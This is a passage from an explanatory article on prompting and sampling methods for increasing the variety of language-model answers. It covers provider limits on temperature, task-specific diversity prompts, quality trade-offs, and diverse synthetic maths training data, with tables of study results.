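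Even a list prompt can need a lot of testing. Geng and colleagues tried lists of 8 to 256 answers on many open models before settling on 8 for stories and 32 for chat and images. They describe this tuning as critical. They also had to add a target length of 400 words to the Verbalized Sampling prompt for stories, because without it the models wrote single-sentence snippets.

Using multilingual prompts requires someone who can read each language. The answers also need checking, because the method has produced invented names and lowered some models' accuracy in mathematics.

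### Who can change the sampling settings?

Raising the temperature is free, but not every service allows it. Geng and colleagues could not change it for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 in thinking mode, in which the model reasons before it answers, so for those models they left out the methods that required a higher temperature.

The restriction also applies to newer models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the temperature, top-p and token-probability settings from a request unless they turn reasoning off. They can't turn it off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. With GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, they have to choose between reasoning and control over sampling.

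Anthropic's models have similar limits. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, allows only a temperature of 1.0 for Claude Fable 5, according to its page on the model. Top-p must be at least 0.99, which removes almost nothing, and top-k is unavailable. Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error if a request changes the temperature or top-p, according to LiteLLM, a tool that connects software to many providers' models.

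Claude Sonnet 5 doesn't accept these settings either, but OpenRouter ignores them without returning an error. A researcher could therefore set different temperatures and unknowingly compare identical conditions. This may be why a temperature of 0 made no difference to many of the models Parikh tested through OpenRouter.

Some older models gave users more control over sampling. In 2025, Jain and colleagues could set the temperature as high as 2 for GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and as high as 1 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

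Methods that read or change the scores of every token, such as conformative decoding, generally work only with open models. Limited access also rules out some prompt edits. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 rejects requests that supply the beginning of the model's reply, so users can't start its reasoning in another language that way. Prompts that use lists, personas or outlines need only an ordinary text box.

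### Which differences count?

Extra variety is worthwhile only if it is the kind the user wants. Jain and colleagues sort requests into eight categories by what would make two answers meaningfully different.

| Task | Example | What counts as a real difference |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | Another correct answer |
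| Random choice | Roll a make-believe die | Another option |
| Problem with one answer | How many divisors does 196 have? | Another method |
| Problem with many solutions | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | Another solution or method |
| Encyclopedic question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | Another factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Other creative elements, such as plot or tone |
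| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | Another view |

To check these definitions, they asked 22 people to judge 105 pairs of answers as "same" or "different". Half saw the relevant definition, and the other half decided for themselves what a meaningful difference was. The two groups' majority verdicts were closely correlated (0.90).

Language models given the definitions also agreed closely with the people who had not seen them, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.63 for a measure of vocabulary. The models' advantage over embedding distance was less clear for creative writing, where the correlation was 0.79 for embedding distance and ranged from 0.67 to 0.87 for the three model judges. People also agreed with one another least often on this task. Each category had only 15 pairs, so the figures for single categories are rough.

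### General and task-specific prompts

Jain and colleagues then compared three ways of getting five answers to each of 344 requests. They repeated the request at a low, medium or high temperature, used multi-turn prompting, or used list prompting, with the instruction in the system message.

The multi-turn and list prompts were each tested in two versions. The general version asks for "different" responses. In the task-specific version, the model first assigns the request to one of the eight categories, then receives an instruction written for that category. For creative writing, the instruction is to vary elements such as tone, genre, point of view, theme and structure. For a question with one correct answer, the model may change the wording but must keep the answer the same.

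The table shows the average number of meaningfully different answers out of five for Claude 4 Sonnet.

| Task | T = 1 | Multi-turn, general | Multi-turn, specific | List, general | List, specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Several correct answers | 1.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Random choice | 2.1 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Problem with one answer | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
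| Problem with many solutions | 1.4 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Encyclopedic question | 1.1 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Creative writing | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Advice or opinion | 1.3 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 4.3 |

A general prompt was enough when the request made clear what should vary, as with naming a country. For other requests, telling the model what should vary usually helped. In creative writing, the task-specific list raised the number of different answers out of five by more than one, and it requires little more than a short extra call to classify the request.

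Temperature added little variety on the open-ended tasks. Raising GPT-4o's temperature from 0 to 2 increased the number of different views on requests for advice only from 1.1 to 1.2. On questions with one correct answer, where variety is least wanted, the number of different answers rose from 1.6 to 2.4, so the model contradicted itself more often. A general list also gave 1.9 different answers to these questions, while the task-specific list gave exactly one.

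That consistency is not always an advantage. Most of these questions came from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions so hard that GPT-4o gets fewer than 40% right. If five separate answers disagree, that warns the user that the model may be guessing. Telling the model to keep its answer the same removes this warning, even when the first answer is wrong.

The results for random choices also need careful interpretation. Five different answers get a perfect score, but five rolls of a fair die are all different only 9% of the time, so a list that never repeats a number is varied without being a good imitation of chance.

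### Does the added variety lower quality?

Jain and colleagues argue that the supposed trade-off between diversity and quality may come partly from using the wrong measures. GPT-4o's quality dropped sharply as diversity increased when they measured diversity by vocabulary and quality with a reward model, which scores every kind of answer in the same way. The drop was negligible when they instead counted meaningful differences and graded each answer from 1 to 5 against a checklist written for the request, though it was more noticeable in the two small open models they tested.

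Some of that improvement may come from the grading scale. A checklist can confirm that a letter apologises and gives a reason, but may not detect duller prose. Other studies with different graders found that lists lowered quality, especially long lists and lists of full stories. The evidence therefore supports asking for about five answers without much concern about quality, but doesn't extend to 50.

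The diversity scores also somewhat favour the task-specific prompts, because the judges count the kinds of difference those prompts specify. This is less of a concern because people in the human study who were not given the definitions mostly agreed with the judges.

The method also depends on the model choosing the right category. The three commercial models matched the human labels on 82% to 86% of requests, but Llama 3.1 8B matched them on only 56% and Mistral 7B on 46%. A person who writes their own prompt can skip this step by saying what should differ.

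### Synthetic training data

Developers also use language models to write training examples for other models. Variety matters here because a model learns little more from a thousand near-copies of one exercise than from the first few.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether more varied prompting helps. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition maths questions with each method, and Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions. The researchers then fine-tuned three small Qwen models on each set and tested them on three maths benchmarks. The table shows the average accuracy of the three models.

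| How the questions were written | GPT-4.1's questions | Gemini's questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.8% | 32.8% | 32.8% |
| Direct sampling | 30.7% | 30.4% | 30.6% |
| Direct sampling, reasoning first | 34.0% | 33.4% | 33.7% |
| Multi-turn prompting | 34.4% | 32.1% | 33.2% |
| List prompting | 34.5% | 34.1% | 34.3% |
| Verbalized Sampling | 37.3% | 34.9% | 36.1% |
| Verbalized Sampling, several turns | 38.2% | 36.7% | 37.5% |

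Models trained on questions from direct sampling did worse on average than models with no extra training. Training on questions from plain lists gave a small gain, and training on those from Verbalized Sampling gave a larger one. Verbalized Sampling beat lists by 2.8 percentage points with GPT-4.1's questions but only 0.8 with Gemini's.

Variety may not explain all of the gain in accuracy. Asking the model to reason before writing each question raised accuracy by about three points over direct sampling, nearly as much as asking for a list. Better or harder questions could raise accuracy just as more varied ones could, and this comparison doesn't separate these effects. Each result also comes from one set of questions per generator, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

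Personas are another way to vary training data. Geng and colleagues took personas from Nemotron-Personas-USA, a public collection of invented Americans. With GPT-5.5, personas raised the quality-gated Vendi score, a measure of variety, from 1.9 to 3.2 for chat and from 5.3 to 6.7 for stories. Almost as many answers passed the quality threshold as with direct sampling. The study did not train a model on the answers, so it doesn't show whether they would make better training data.

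Earlier research suggests that the benefit depends on what the trained model has to do. Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, concluded that the quality of training data matters most for tasks similar to the training examples, while diversity matters most for unfamiliar ones. They also found that increasing one often reduces the other. A developer who needs a model for one narrow, predictable task may therefore benefit more from removing bad examples than from adding personas.

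### Matching the method to the need

The table lists the best-supported methods for common needs. Most of the evidence comes from one or two studies, often with older models, so the table is a starting point for a small test on the user's own task.

| Need | Method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One factual reply | A plain prompt | A higher temperature made GPT-4o contradict itself more often (Jain and colleagues) |
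| A few ideas or opinions | One short list, with an instruction saying what should differ | Claude 4 Sonnet gave 4.3 different views out of five, compared with 1.3 at a temperature of 1 (Jain and colleagues) |
| A large pool of short answers | Several long lists that ask for distinct answers | Lists came second only to Gacha Decoding on chat requests, with far fewer calls (Geng and colleagues) |
| A large pool of stories | Random picks from lists of plans, then one call per story | Picking from complete plans kept about 80% of Gacha Decoding's variety in stories (Geng and colleagues) |
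| An estimate of survey results | A request for the whole distribution of answers | GPT-4o's error was 0.22, compared with 0.46 for 100 personas, which also tend to flatten groups (Jang and colleagues) |
| Separate simulated respondents | Personas with shuffled options and wording | Shuffling cut GPT-4o's error from 0.46 to 0.36 (Jang and colleagues) |
| A problem whose answers software can check | Several attempts, each starting from its own short plan | Ten attempts solved 55 of 182 programming problems, compared with 48 for direct sampling (Ahmed and colleagues) |
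| A problem decided by a vote among attempts | The best single prompt, repeated | Varied prompts brought no clear gain in the AI Mathematical Olympiad (Nitarach) |
| Maths questions for training | Verbalized Sampling or lists | Both led to more accurate models than direct sampling (Zhang and colleagues) |
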